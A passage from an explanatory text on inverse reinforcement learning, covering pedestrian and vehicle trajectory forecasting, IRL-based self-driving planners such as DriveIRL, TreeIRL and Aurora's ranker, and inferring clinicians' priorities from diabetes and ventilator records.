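PROCAB and Google Maps applied IRL to routes several kilometers long, but a robot in a corridor or a self-driving car at a junction needs to predict where the people around it will be in the next few seconds. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon extended maximum entropy IRL to this problem in 2009. Networks that output trajectories directly now dominate the main driving benchmarks, although a few recent systems use an inferred reward inside such a network.

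### Treating a pedestrian as a planner

The method learns from recorded walks how strongly people avoid each kind of ground. To forecast a new walk, it estimates the probability of each possible goal, much as PROCAB did for taxis, then uses the maximum entropy formula to spread probability over the paths to each goal.

Suppose a person leaving a shop is heading for a bus stop with probability 0.6 or a car in the parking lot with probability 0.4. The person can reach the bus stop by a 50-meter sidewalk or a 40-meter shortcut across the lot. If the learned cost is 0.10 per meter of sidewalk and 0.15 per meter of lot, the two routes have total costs of 5 and 6, and a person going to the bus stop takes the sidewalk about 73% of the time. The probability that this person will walk through the lot is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.27, or about 56%. If a truck then blocks the shortcut but not the way to the car,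 that probability drops to 40%. The model needs no new training data, because only the set of available routes has changed.

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, developed such a model for a robot that must move among people without getting in their way. They learned a cost function from features of the surroundings and gave the model's forecasts to the robot's planner, which balanced reaching its goal quickly against disrupting pedestrians. They reported that the forecasts improved the robot's paths, and argued that the learned costs would still apply if the surroundings physically changed, and in entirely different places. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), a survey of the field, calls the work influential.

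### Activity forecasting from video

In *Activity Forecasting*, Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012) tested the claim about different places on ordinary video. Their 92 clips came from two outdoor scenes, 56 from one and 36 from the other, and showed people walking up to a car, leaving a car or passing through.

Software labeled each part of the image as one of nine types, such as grass, sidewalk, building or car. Each label gave the model four features, which were the probability of that label at a given spot and three measures of how close the spot was to anything with that label. The model could therefore learn that people avoid walking through cars and also keep some distance from them. A constant feature represented travel time, and three more came from the software that tracked the pedestrian, for a total of 40. The states were cells on the ground, and the actions were moves between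 them.

In the first test, Kitani and colleagues gave the model a walk's start and destination and measured how much probability it assigned to the moves the pedestrian made. They report this as a log loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability, so lower is better:

| Method | Log loss per step | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1.594 | 20% |
| One-step model with scene features | 1.935 | 14% |
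| Counts of past moves at each spot | 2.152 | 12% |
| Random walk | 2.197 | 11% |

Small differences per step add up, so over 20 steps the IRL model would give the real path about 900 times the probability that the one-step model does. Some of this lead is probably because the IRL model used the destination, while the one-step model used only neighboring cells. Counting did little better than chance because there were too few clips to show what people usually do at each spot.

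When the destination was unknown, the researchers placed candidates around the edge of the scene or, for people approaching a car, at the corners of the detected cars. For most activities, the forecasts improved little after the model had processed the first 30% of the walk.

To test transfer, Kitani and colleagues measured the average distance between forecast and real paths, in pixels on a map of the ground. On the first scene, weights learned from the second gave an error of 10.4 pixels, compared with 9.9 for weights learned on the first scene itself. On the second scene, weights learned from the first did better than the scene's own, with an error of 7.5 pixels versus 9.0. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of training clips from the first scene. The test was fairly easy, because both scenes came from the same video collection and showed the same three activities. Google's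 road costs, by comparison, lost accuracy when researchers moved them between regions.

### What makes traffic harder

When Kitani and colleagues compared two paths, they let each point match one up to 15 time steps earlier or later. A forecast with the right path could therefore score well even if its pace was wrong. Timing matters more in traffic, where a driver needs to know whether a pedestrian will be in the crosswalk in two seconds or in four.

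The planner also needs a list of goals, and someone who stops halfway to talk to a friend may not be heading for any of them. In *First Person Activity Forecasting*, Rhinehart and Kitani (2017) tried to learn the list from a camera worn by the person. Their algorithm, DARKO, learns the states, transitions, goals and rewards together and updates them as the video comes in. It can forecast activities far in the future and outside the camera's view. This suits a device that follows one person's habits, but a car usually sees a pedestrian only once, for a few seconds.

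Kitani and colleagues modeled only the effect of the static scene, but people also react to one another. Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2012), in *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories*, used maximum entropy learning to help robots anticipate interactions with pedestrians. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the social forces method, which models walkers as if forces pushed and pulled them. They also used their algorithm to steer a real robot. *Forecasting Interactive Dynamics of Pedestrians with Fictitious Play* (2016) combines maximum entropy IRL with fictitious play, a game theory technique in which each player repeatedly responds to a forecast of what the others will do.

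Planning for everyone at once quickly becomes impractical. On a grid of 25 by 25 cells, one pedestrian can be in 625 places, two in about 390,000 combinations of places, and three in about 244 million. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) presents a mathematical shortcut that makes the joint problem tractable but slightly lowers accuracy. A vehicle must also repeat its forecasts many times a second, which leaves little time to plan for every road user and every possible goal.

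### Networks that output trajectories directly

Most current forecasting models use direct imitation to predict how other road users will move. A network takes in a map and the last second or two of everyone's motion, and outputs several possible trajectories, each with a confidence score. Training moves its output closer to what people did next. The network does not need a list of goals or a planner, and it can learn how people react to one another if the recordings contain enough examples.

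This became practical with large driving datasets. The self-driving company Waymo's Open Motion Dataset has more than 500,000 recorded segments, compared with Kitani and colleagues' 92 clips. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Mode-as-Sequence* that early networks drew the scene as an overhead image and processed it like a photograph, which lost detail and took a lot of computation. Later ones represented lanes and vehicle tracks as connected line segments. Some of these still chose a goal first and then filled in the path to it, but most leading models now use transformers to produce several complete trajectories at once.

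A recording shows only one future, even when a driver could equally well have turned or gone straight. The usual remedy is to have the network propose, say, six trajectories and to train only the one closest to what happened. Zhou and colleagues point out that this often leaves the network with near-duplicates and unreliable confidence scores. Their own model, Parallel ModeSeq, puts its proposals in order:

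1. An encoder summarizes the map and the past motion, relating each road user to nearby lanes and to other road users.
2. The decoder has six slots, one for each possible future of the whole scene. Each slot can read the slots before it but not those after it, so later slots can cover what earlier ones missed.
3. Within each slot, the road users' forecasts exchange information, which helps to make them compatible.
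4. Small networks turn each slot into one trajectory per road user and a single confidence score for the scene.
5. The model sorts the slots by confidence and refines them again, through six layers in all.

During training, the algorithm looks for the first slot whose forecast falls within a set distance of the recorded path. It moves that forecast closer to the recording, raises its confidence and lowers the confidence of the rest. Suppose the limit is one meter and only the second and fourth forecasts fall within it, off by 0.9 and 0.4 meters. The usual method would train the fourth because it is closest, but this one trains the second and pushes the fourth toward some other plausible future. In a test on single road users, the change improved the ranking of forecasts and reduced misses, but added about a centimeter to the average error.

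Each slot describes the whole scene, so the model also doesn't have to combine separate forecasts for each road user. Six forecasts for each of eight road users, the maximum in Waymo's *Motion Prediction* task, would make about 1.7 million combinations. Parallel ModeSeq takes about 48 milliseconds per scene, fast enough for roughly 20 forecasts a second.

### Results on the Waymo benchmark

Parallel ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 *Interaction Prediction* challenge. Each model receives one second of motion and a map, and predicts the next eight seconds for two road users who are likely to affect each other. It may submit up to six joint forecasts. A miss means none of them came close enough to both road users' real positions. Waymo ranks entries by soft mAP, which measures whether the most confident forecasts are the accurate ones and has a perfect score of 1.

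Zhou and colleagues compare their model with ten other entries, including IMPACT and TrajFlow, which had the next-best Soft mAP scores. The errors below are for the closest of the six forecasts, and all figures are averages over three time horizons and three types of road user:

| Entry | Average error | Final error | Miss rate | Soft mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's baseline network | 1.91 m | 5.03 m | 77.5% | 0.069 |
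| TrajFlow | 0.94 m | 2.15 m | 41.8% | 0.259 |
| IMPACT | 0.97 m | 2.27 m | 43.2% | 0.272 |
| Parallel ModeSeq | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 37.8% | 0.298 |

The errors in the table understate how far off each entry would be in use, because they are measured on the closest of six forecasts, and a vehicle on the road doesn't know which one that will be. In more than a third of cases, all six of the winner's forecasts missed. In 19% of all cases, its most confident forecast had a road user overlapping with another road user or object, and this rose to 29% for pairs that included a pedestrian but no cyclist. A direct predictor has to learn from examples that people avoid collisions, while an engineer can write this into a planner as a cost.

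Parallel ModeSeq uses no inferred reward in its network or its training, and Zhou and colleagues do not mention IRL in their review of earlier predictors. The 2025 contest is the most recent, since Waymo announces no formal challenges for 2026 on its *Challenges* page, although the leaderboards remain open.

### Inferred rewards for vehicles

Two 2025 surveys, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* and *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, still describe IRL as one approach to forecasting. Some of the methods they cover learn one reward for a driver's intentions and another for the exact trajectory.

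*GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a vehicle predictor built around maximum entropy IRL. One network reads the map and recent motion and assigns a reward to each cell of a 25-by-25 grid around the vehicle. A planner then computes the probability of each move, and the system samples 600 plans. A second network turns each plan into a smooth trajectory with a position for every moment, and the system groups the 600 trajectories into six forecasts. It assigns a forecast more confidence if many of the sampled plans lead to it.

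This design addresses several earlier difficulties. The network estimates where a vehicle might end up, so nobody has to list the goals, and the second stage supplies the timing. Planning on a 100-by-100 grid would have been very slow, so Pei and colleagues used the coarser grid and restored the detail afterward. They forecast one vehicle at a time and left joint forecasting to future work.

In a second system, described in *Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an inferred reward guides a larger trajectory network. Both studies used recorded data from Argoverse and nuScenes, two other public driving datasets, and neither gives results on Waymo's benchmark. The older Argoverse benchmark asks for three seconds of motion. Its ranking score adds the final error of the closest of six forecasts to a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the confidence the model gave that forecast. These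 results are for versions that combine several models:

| Method | Inferred reward | Final error | Confidence penalty | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPNet | No | 1.086 m | 0.591 | 1.677 |
| Foresight in Motion | Yes | 1.120 m | 0.573 | 1.693 |
| GoIRL | Yes | 1.126 m | 0.568 | 1.695 |
| Wayformer | No | 1.162 m | 0.579 | 1.741 |

The two systems with inferred rewards were better at identifying which of their own forecasts was best, but HPNet's forecasts were closer to the truth and it ranked higher overall. In the GoIRL paper, Pei and colleagues describe their results as state of the art but leave HPNet out of the comparison. They include it in their later paper.

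Predictors that used inferred rewards did better on nuScenes, where forecasts cover six seconds. GoIRL's average error for the best of five forecasts was 0.86 meters and Foresight in Motion's was 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the best direct predictor they list. But P2T, an earlier predictor that also used IRL, had an error of 1.45 meters. P2T represented the map as an overhead image, while GoIRL represents it as a graph of lanes, so much of the progress since P2T may come from better map features.

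Pei and colleagues also removed the reward from Foresight in Motion, which raised its final error on Argoverse's validation data from 1.01 to 2.19 meters. This shows that their network depends on the reward, but not that direct predictors in general need one. Ordinary direct networks have final errors of about 1.2 meters on Argoverse's test data, so the version without the reward was unusually weak.

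### Unfamiliar scenes, little data and explanations

The argument for planning is strongest when a scene changes in a way the training data did not cover. Pei and colleagues edited recorded scenes to make part of the road undrivable, as a barrier would. GoIRL's forecasts went around the closed area, while forecasts from DSP, the only direct predictor the researchers knew of that accounts for drivable areas, still went through it. The researchers show example scenes but give no success rate, and they compare GoIRL only with DSP. The test also assumes that the vehicle has already detected the barrier and marked it on its map.

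Some recent evidence suggests that inferred rewards help when data is scarce. The 2024 crowd study learned from only a few trajectories at a busy intersection on a university campus. Its forecasts had lower errors than those of single-agent IRL, direct imitation and generative models. However, the researchers could compare it only with methods that had public code and accepted their data format. Results on a small campus dataset are also a poor guide to performance on half a million driving segments.

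How easily people can interpret an inferred reward depends on its form. In Kitani and colleagues' model, a person can read off how strongly walkers prefer sidewalk to grass. GoIRL's reward comes from a network with 2.8 million parameters, so its map shows where the model expects a vehicle to go but not which property of the scene is responsible. *SocialTraj* (2025) describes a compromise that is easier to interpret. It uses IRL to estimate a driver's social value orientation, the weight the driver gives to other people's interests, and updates the estimate as the vehicle moves. A separate network then uses this estimate to generate the trajectories.

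Part of the planning view can also be useful without an inferred reward. *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sukup, Bighashdel and Jancura, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a widely used pedestrian prediction network, treating a forecast as either a single decision or a sequence of 12. On every dataset tested, this gave more accurate forecasts than ordinary supervised training of the same network. Despite the paper's title, the reward is based on how close the forecast stays to the recorded path, so the gain does not depend on inferring what pedestrians prefer.

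## Planners for self-driving cars and trucks

A few developers have used a reward inferred from human driving to choose a self-driving vehicle's trajectory. Baidu used IRL to tune a planner's cost function, Motional tested two planners with learned rewards in Las Vegas traffic, and Aurora has described IRL as part of the system that drives its commercial trucks. Motional and Aurora use the learned reward to select from trajectories that other software generates.

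### Propose, score and drive

This design, which engineers call propose-and-score or proposer-ranker planning, repeats a short cycle several times a second:

1. Generate a set of candidate trajectories for the next several seconds.
2. Remove candidates that break a fixed rule, such as one against likely collisions. Some planners skip this step.
3. Give each remaining candidate a score with the learned reward.
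4. Start driving the candidate with the highest score, then begin again with new sensor data.

The design lets engineers write down the parts of driving that are easy to specify, such as what a truck can physically do and that it should stay on the road. It is much harder to write a formula for how early to brake behind a slowing car, or how large a gap to leave, so these parts of the score are learned from human drivers.

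To train the score, developers take a recorded moment of human driving, generate the candidates that the planner would have considered, and find the one closest to what the driver did next. They then adjust the scoring network to make that candidate more probable under the maximum entropy formula:

P(nearest candidate) = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all candidates

In the taxi study, calculating this sum required repeated planning. Here it covers perhaps a hundred candidates, so a computer can score each one and add up the results. This formula is called the softmax, and it is the standard last step of a network that sorts images into categories. Training the scorer is the same kind of classification, with the candidates as the categories and the one nearest the human's path as the right answer.

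Suppose a car has three candidates:

| Candidate | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 2 | 67% |
| Hold speed | 1 | 24% |
| Speed up | 0 | 9% |

The training penalty is minus the logarithm of P, the probability the scorer gave to the right answer. It is 0.41 if the human braked gently and 2.41 if the human sped up, about six times as much. Motional multiplies the penalty by (1 − P)², known as focal loss, which increases the ratio to about 44. Training then concentrates on moments that the scorer gets wrong rather than on the many hours of routine driving.

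### How far this differs from direct imitation

Training a model only to predict which of a hundred options a human would pick is very close to direct imitation with a restricted set of actions, because the training data and the objective are the same. The scores it gives the options also have no meaning outside their own scene, since adding the same number to every score in a scene leaves the probabilities unchanged. A planner can use the scores to rank the options at one moment, but an engineer can't use them to tell whether one drive was better than another.

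The practical differences come mostly from the list of candidate trajectories. The scorer can consider where each candidate leads, such as how soon it would cause a collision. If a rule eliminates the top-ranked candidate, the planner still has a ranking of the rest, whereas a network that outputs a single trajectory has no alternative. The list can also keep small errors from compounding if every candidate brings the car back to its lane.

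An inferred reward is supposed to remain useful when the planner changes. Motional's work does not test this, because its engineers retrained the scorer when they replaced the software that generates candidates. Retraining was a sensible precaution, since Crusher's engineers had found that costs learned with one planner could be unsafe with another.

### From Baidu's cost tuning to the Las Vegas Strip

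Baidu's researchers wanted to reduce the manual work of tuning the cost function in Apollo, the company's self-driving platform. In *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fan, Xia and colleagues trained the cost function to rank each recorded human trajectory above others sampled in the same situation. They tuned the planner on recordings before testing it in simulation and on public roads, and reported that it performed well.

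Motional went further and trained a neural network to make the final choice. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) present DriveIRL in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which they call the first learning-based planner to use IRL to drive a car in dense urban traffic. Its generator usually produces 50 to 150 candidate trajectories, all following the planned route, with accelerations from a hard brake to a moderate speed-up.

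The scoring network is small, with about 88,700 parameters, and relies on six kinds of hand-designed features, including the time to a collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead, and how well a candidate continues the car's motion over the past second. When the researchers removed the collision feature, the share of simulated scenarios with a collision rose from 0.1% to 5.5%.

The data came from about 556 hours of driving by skilled human drivers in Las Vegas, and Phan-Minh and colleagues used three-fifths of it for training. They left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn how to follow traffic.

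The researchers also tried training the scorer on the human's exact path instead of the generated path closest to it. In 1,000 simulated scenarios, this lowered the comfort score from 0.84 to 0.55 and raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 1.2%. They point out that human paths come from a different distribution than the generated ones, and that no human path is available when the car drives itself. The network may have learned to pick out the human's path, which doesn't help it choose among paths that all come from the same generator.

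The nearest candidate can also be a bad example if it passes closer to another vehicle than the human did, so the researchers removed possibly unsafe candidates before looking for the nearest one. Without this step, the collision rate was 3.6%.

DriveIRL was better at resembling human drivers than at avoiding collisions. On 3,000 test scenarios, its average distance from the human's path was about half that of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's speed from its distance to the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds. DriveIRL collided in 0.3% of scenarios and the formula in 0.5%, a difference of only about six collisions. The formula scored higher on comfort, at 0.90 versus 0.83.

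A safety filter reduced DriveIRL's collision rate to 0.1%. The filter simulates the car following a candidate trajectory for one second and then braking firmly, while all other vehicles brake even harder. It rejects the candidate if the car would come within 1.5 meters of the vehicle ahead. For example, at a steady 10 meters per second (about 22 miles per hour), the car would travel 10 meters in the first second and another 20 while braking. A vehicle ahead at the same speed would stop in about 14 meters, so the car must start at least 17 meters behind it, or slightly more to allow for the time the brakes take to reach full force.

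Motional then tested both versions on the Las Vegas Strip with a trained operator ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the operator intervened twice because of undesired behavior. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator never had to intervene for that reason. The operator drove the remaining miles because the test rules required it in certain areas.

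These distances are too short to show that the filter helped. A planner that needed a takeover every seven miles on average would have a better than one-in-three chance of driving 6.9 miles without one. In Motional's later and longer tests, the filtered version needed a takeover about every seven miles.

### TreeIRL and its search for candidates

By 2025, Motional's researchers had concluded that DriveIRL's generator was its weak point. Most of the candidate trajectories it produced accelerated or braked too much for the situation, and sometimes the safety filter rejected every reasonable one. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo.

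TreeIRL's search treats the next eight seconds as 16 decisions, one every half second. For each decision, the car can choose among five levels of jerk, which is how quickly its acceleration changes. That gives about 150 billion possible sequences, and the search explores a small part of them in 400 rounds:

1. Starting from the car's present situation, follow choices that have scored well so far, with a bonus for those that the search has rarely tried.
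2. On reaching a situation the search has not seen before, simulate the remaining seconds with the Intelligent Driver Model.
3. Add up the rewards along the way, and use the total to update the average for each choice that led there.

A tree search normally ends by selecting one action. Tomov and colleagues instead keep 100 trajectories from the most-explored parts of the tree, and an IRL scorer selects the one that looks most like human driving. The search is supposed to choose the general behavior, such as slowing down, and the scorer decides how to carry it out, such as gradually or abruptly.

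The search uses a separate reward, which the researchers wrote by hand. It penalizes collisions, small gaps, jerk, strong acceleration and departures from the speed limit. Collisions and small gaps have weights of 10, and no other term has a weight above 0.2. People therefore still choose how to trade safety against progress, and IRL affects only which of the resulting trajectories is chosen. Tomov and colleagues suggest learning the search reward as well, but they have not tried it.

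They trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving with the same classification method as before. To find the candidate nearest to the human's path, they gave most weight to the first part of the trajectory. A human driver may speed up after four seconds because a light has turned green, and a planner can't learn to anticipate that from the scene at the start.

The search also had to be fast, because the car needed a new plan at least ten times a second. Tomov and colleagues had trained another network by reinforcement learning to guide the search, but using it to simulate the remaining seconds took between 570 and 910 milliseconds per plan. With the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula, the search took about 10 milliseconds on a laptop, so they used that instead.

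### What happened on the road

Motional drove four planners on public roads in Las Vegas, in Hyundai cars with a safety driver and a test engineer on board. Tomov and colleagues report the average distance between takeovers of each type, from which we can work out the counts:

| Planner | Autonomous miles | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 |
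| Tree search alone | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 |

TreeIRL drove the farthest between takeovers, but the size of its lead is uncertain. TreeIRL and the search alone had only 15 takeovers each, so the search's true rate per mile could be anywhere from nearly the same as TreeIRL's to about five times as high. The total of more than 500 miles in the researchers' summary covers all four planners, and TreeIRL drove about half of it.

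Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL's safety as close to two orders of magnitude, or 100 times, better than DriveIRL's. That is true of some types of failure but not of takeovers overall, where the ratio is about 12.5. The types of takeover were:

| Planner | Vehicle ahead | Cut-in | Traffic light | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 25 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
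| Tree search alone | 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| TreeIRL | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

TreeIRL nearly eliminated DriveIRL's most common failures. DriveIRL needed a takeover every 2.6 miles to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, while TreeIRL needed none in 268 miles, which gives the factor of 100. But zero failures in 268 miles is also compatible with a true rate of one every 90 miles. Eleven of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers fit none of the three named types, and the researchers do not break them down further.

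Comparing TreeIRL with DriveIRL also does not show what IRL contributed, because both use an IRL scorer. They differ mainly in the generator, although Motional also used different software to smooth each planner's trajectories before sending them to the car's controls.

Comparing TreeIRL with the search alone is more informative. The two share a generator and smoothing software, but without the scorer the car drives the first trajectory that the search returns. Tomov and colleagues expected the scorer mainly to improve comfort, which they measured in two ways. The people in the car noted uncomfortable moments, and software looked for them in the recorded motion:

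| Miles between events | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Jerky driving, noted by the crew | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| Harsh braking, noted by the crew | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| Mild uncomfortable braking, noted by the crew | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| Harsh braking, found by software | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Mild uncomfortable braking, found by software | 7.2 | 15.8 |
| Brake taps, found by software | 1.08 | 1.11 |

The crew reported a large improvement, but the software measured a clear one only in mild braking. People may notice discomfort that the software does not detect. They may also judge a new planner more favorably if they know it is in use, and Tomov and colleagues do not describe any attempt to hide this from the crew. The scorer probably made the ride smoother, though by less than the crew's notes suggest.

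Takeovers also depend on judgment. When the researchers replayed the situations in simulation, they found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. They argue that takeovers are still a good measure of how safe passengers would feel.

TreeIRL controls only the car's speed along the center of its lane. It doesn't change lanes or steer around a parked truck, and the researchers expect that adding sideways movement would require far more searching. The field trial therefore tested only one part of driving. With a safety driver on board and one takeover every 18 miles, the system was still far from ready for a service without drivers.

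### Aurora's trucks

Aurora has the longest record on the road. Its chief scientist, Drew Bagnell, worked on both Crusher and the Pittsburgh taxi study. In the company blog post *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) describes a proposer-ranker planner that chooses a new trajectory many times a second. It proposes only movements that a truck can physically make.

The ranker assigns each proposal a reward that depends on the surrounding scene, and Aurora trains it to make expert human driving as probable as possible. Bagnell names maximum entropy IRL and LEARCH, the method that made Crusher's maps, as the core techniques. The ranker has two other sources of guidance:

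- **Preference labels.** Aurora's annotators label simulated situations that human drivers rarely face or handle inconsistently. The post compares this to training a language model on people's choices between answers.
- **Fixed rules.** Engineers write these for things that are easier to specify than to learn, such as staying on the roadway, and for rare dangers such as a vehicle coming the wrong way on an interstate.

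These additions fill gaps in the demonstrations. Careful drivers almost never show how to respond to wrong-way traffic, and a driver who meets it for the first time may react badly.

According to Aurora, its trucks had driven more than 370,000 miles without a human driver by April 2026, with no collision attributed to its system. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts the total at 440,000 miles by June. In its July report on the second quarter, Aurora (2026) says only that its trucks have driven hundreds of thousands of driverless miles, again with no collisions attributed to the system.

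A person was on board for at least some of these miles. One of Aurora's partners had requested an observer, and in May Aurora was still preparing to launch a new truck model that could operate without one. The fleet was also small. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) quotes Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, as saying that 25 trucks were operating and that the company expected to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year.

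Aurora's customers pay for these deliveries, so this counts as service use. It is among the strongest evidence that a company has relied on IRL where a mistake could kill someone. Even with no collisions in 370,000 miles, the true collision rate could be as high as one per 120,000 miles or so, and Aurora itself decides which collisions to attribute to its system.

The mileage is also weak evidence about IRL in particular, because the trucks depend on long-range sensors, forecasts of other vehicles, fixed rules and preference labels as well as on demonstrations. Aurora could find out what IRL adds by keeping the proposals and rules the same, replacing the ranker with one tuned by hand or trained only on preference labels, and comparing how the trucks drive in simulation. No published comparison of Aurora's system does this.

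Bagnell's description is also more than two years old. Aurora has since introduced new hardware and software, and it does not describe in its quarterly reports how it trains the ranker. It may still use the same techniques, but confirming that would require a current technical description.

### Planners that imitate without a separate reward

Other developers train a network to output a trajectory directly, without scoring candidates. Tesla and the British company Wayve are known for end-to-end driving, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such systems learn much of their behavior by direct imitation, and developers can then improve them with reinforcement learning.

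*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, gave an early demonstration of why the second step might be necessary. The researchers trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded urban driving. Imitation alone worked well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning reduced failures in the most difficult situations by more than 38%.

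Waymo's researchers wrote a simple reward by hand, which penalized collisions and leaving the road. They did not have to infer one, because the policy learned how people drive through imitation and the reward only had to discourage outcomes that everyone agrees are bad. TreeIRL similarly uses a hand-written reward for safety and human data for style. Its IRL scorer does a job that Waymo's researchers gave to direct imitation.

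Tomov and colleagues compared several of these approaches in 7,051 simulated scenarios from Las Vegas, each 20 seconds long:

| Planner | Main source of its driving behavior | Collisions | Left the drivable area | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based prediction | Direct imitation | 5% | 3% | 3.86 m |
| Gigaflow | Reinforcement learning | 1% | 11% | 8.44 m |
| Tree search alone | Hand-written reward | 1% | 1% | 3.82 m |
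| DriveIRL | IRL scorer | 1% | 1% | 3.53 m |
| TreeIRL | Hand-written reward and IRL scorer | 1% | 1% | 3.75 m |

The imitation network had the most collisions, but its designers built it to forecast traffic, not to drive. TreeIRL uses the same network to predict what other vehicles will do. Gigaflow, which learns by driving among copies of itself, may have done poorly here partly because of Motional's implementation, since the original code was not available. Neither result shows how well a company's best imitation or reinforcement learning system would perform.

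Although the IRL scorer was trained to pick the most human-like candidate, it reduced TreeIRL's average distance from the human's path by only seven centimeters compared with the search alone. It improved smoothness more, lowering peak forward jerk by about 28%.

The companies' operating records cannot show which training method is better. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data compiled in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is a far larger service than Aurora's 25 trucks, but Waymo carries passengers through cities while Aurora hauls freight on highways, and the companies differ in their sensors, maps and funding as well as in how they train their planners.

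## Inferring doctors' priorities from treatment records

Doctors cannot try out treatments on patients the way Motional tested a learned reward in traffic, with a safety driver ready to take over, so researchers who apply IRL to medicine have worked almost entirely with records of past care. They aim to describe what doctors weigh when they treat, such as how many side effects they accept for a smaller tumor, or to supply a reward for software that recommends treatments. Yu, Ren and Liu (2019) had the second aim in *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*. They turned to IRL because other researchers had given inconsistent definitions of the goal in treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

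### From blood tests to a reward

Asoh, Shiro and colleagues (2013), in *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment*, studied heart patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. They used 801 sequences of roughly monthly visits, each about two years long or more, with 32,198 visits in all. They went from records to a reward in four steps:

1. Sort every visit into one of three states by the patient's hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. Values below 6 are normal, 6 to 8 is medium, and anything higher is severe.
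2. Treat the drugs prescribed at the visit as the action. The records contained 38 combinations of drug types.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each combination led from one state to another by the next visit. Add one to every count, so that a change missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.
4. Search for three rewards, one for each state, that make the doctors' prescriptions probable.

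The last step uses Bayesian IRL, which scores each drug combination by the best course of treatment that could follow it, much as it scored turns in Google's tests. The algorithm repeatedly makes a small random change to the reward, works out the best policy again, and is more likely to keep the change if the new reward fits the records better.

The inferred reward was 0.98 for the medium state and 0.01 for each of the others. Taken literally, this means the doctors wanted their patients' blood sugar to stay moderately high. Asoh and colleagues suggest instead that many patients were already in the medium state when they arrived, and that keeping them there was the best the doctors could do. If so, the reward reflects what the doctors could achieve rather than what they wanted.

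The formula in the paper probably contributed too. It turns values into probabilities by dividing by a sum over all states and drug combinations, but the sum should cover only the combinations the doctor could prescribe in the patient's current state. This treats the patient's blood sugar as if the doctor chose it at each visit along with the drugs. Patients were in the medium state at 65% of visits, so a reward that favors this state fits well almost regardless of what the doctors prescribed. The best policy for the inferred reward also did not closely resemble their prescriptions.

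### Seven priorities at the ventilator

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when to take a patient off a breathing machine and how much sedative to give in the meantime. Waiting too long risks complications, while acting too early may mean putting the breathing tube back. The records came from MIMIC, a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Most later studies of this kind also use MIMIC, so their results largely describe the doctors of one hospital.

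The researchers selected 707 stays in which patients received the sedative propofol, and left out patients who died. They described each patient's state by 13 items, such as heart rate, age and ventilator settings. A statistical model filled in values for every ten minutes, although nurses and doctors measure some of these items only once in several hours. Each of the eight possible actions paired having the ventilator on or off with one of four levels of propofol.

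Yu and colleagues defined the terms of the reward themselves, following another hospital's guidelines, and used IRL only to find the weights. They first tried Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, but it did not converge. The feature totals it compares depended on how long patients stayed in intensive care, which can vary for reasons such as a bed shortage. Bayesian IRL avoided this problem.

They cut the records into single steps, each with a state, an action and the state ten minutes later, and used these steps instead of estimating transition probabilities. For any set of candidate weights, the algorithm estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next recorded state. Repeating the calculation carries the effect of later rewards back to earlier decisions.

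These are the weights it inferred:

| Part of the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate, heart rate and blood acidity within set limits | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sudden changes in these measurements | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
| Penalty for poor oxygen readings while off it | 0.08 |
| Keeping the patient on the ventilator | 0.28 |
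| Penalty for putting the patient back on it | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues' own comparison gives little support for their conclusion that doctors care most about stable vital signs and about limiting time on the ventilator. On the 141 stays held back for testing, the inferred weights led to the same action as the doctors' 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for seven equal weights. Two quite different rewards therefore fit the doctors' behavior almost equally well.

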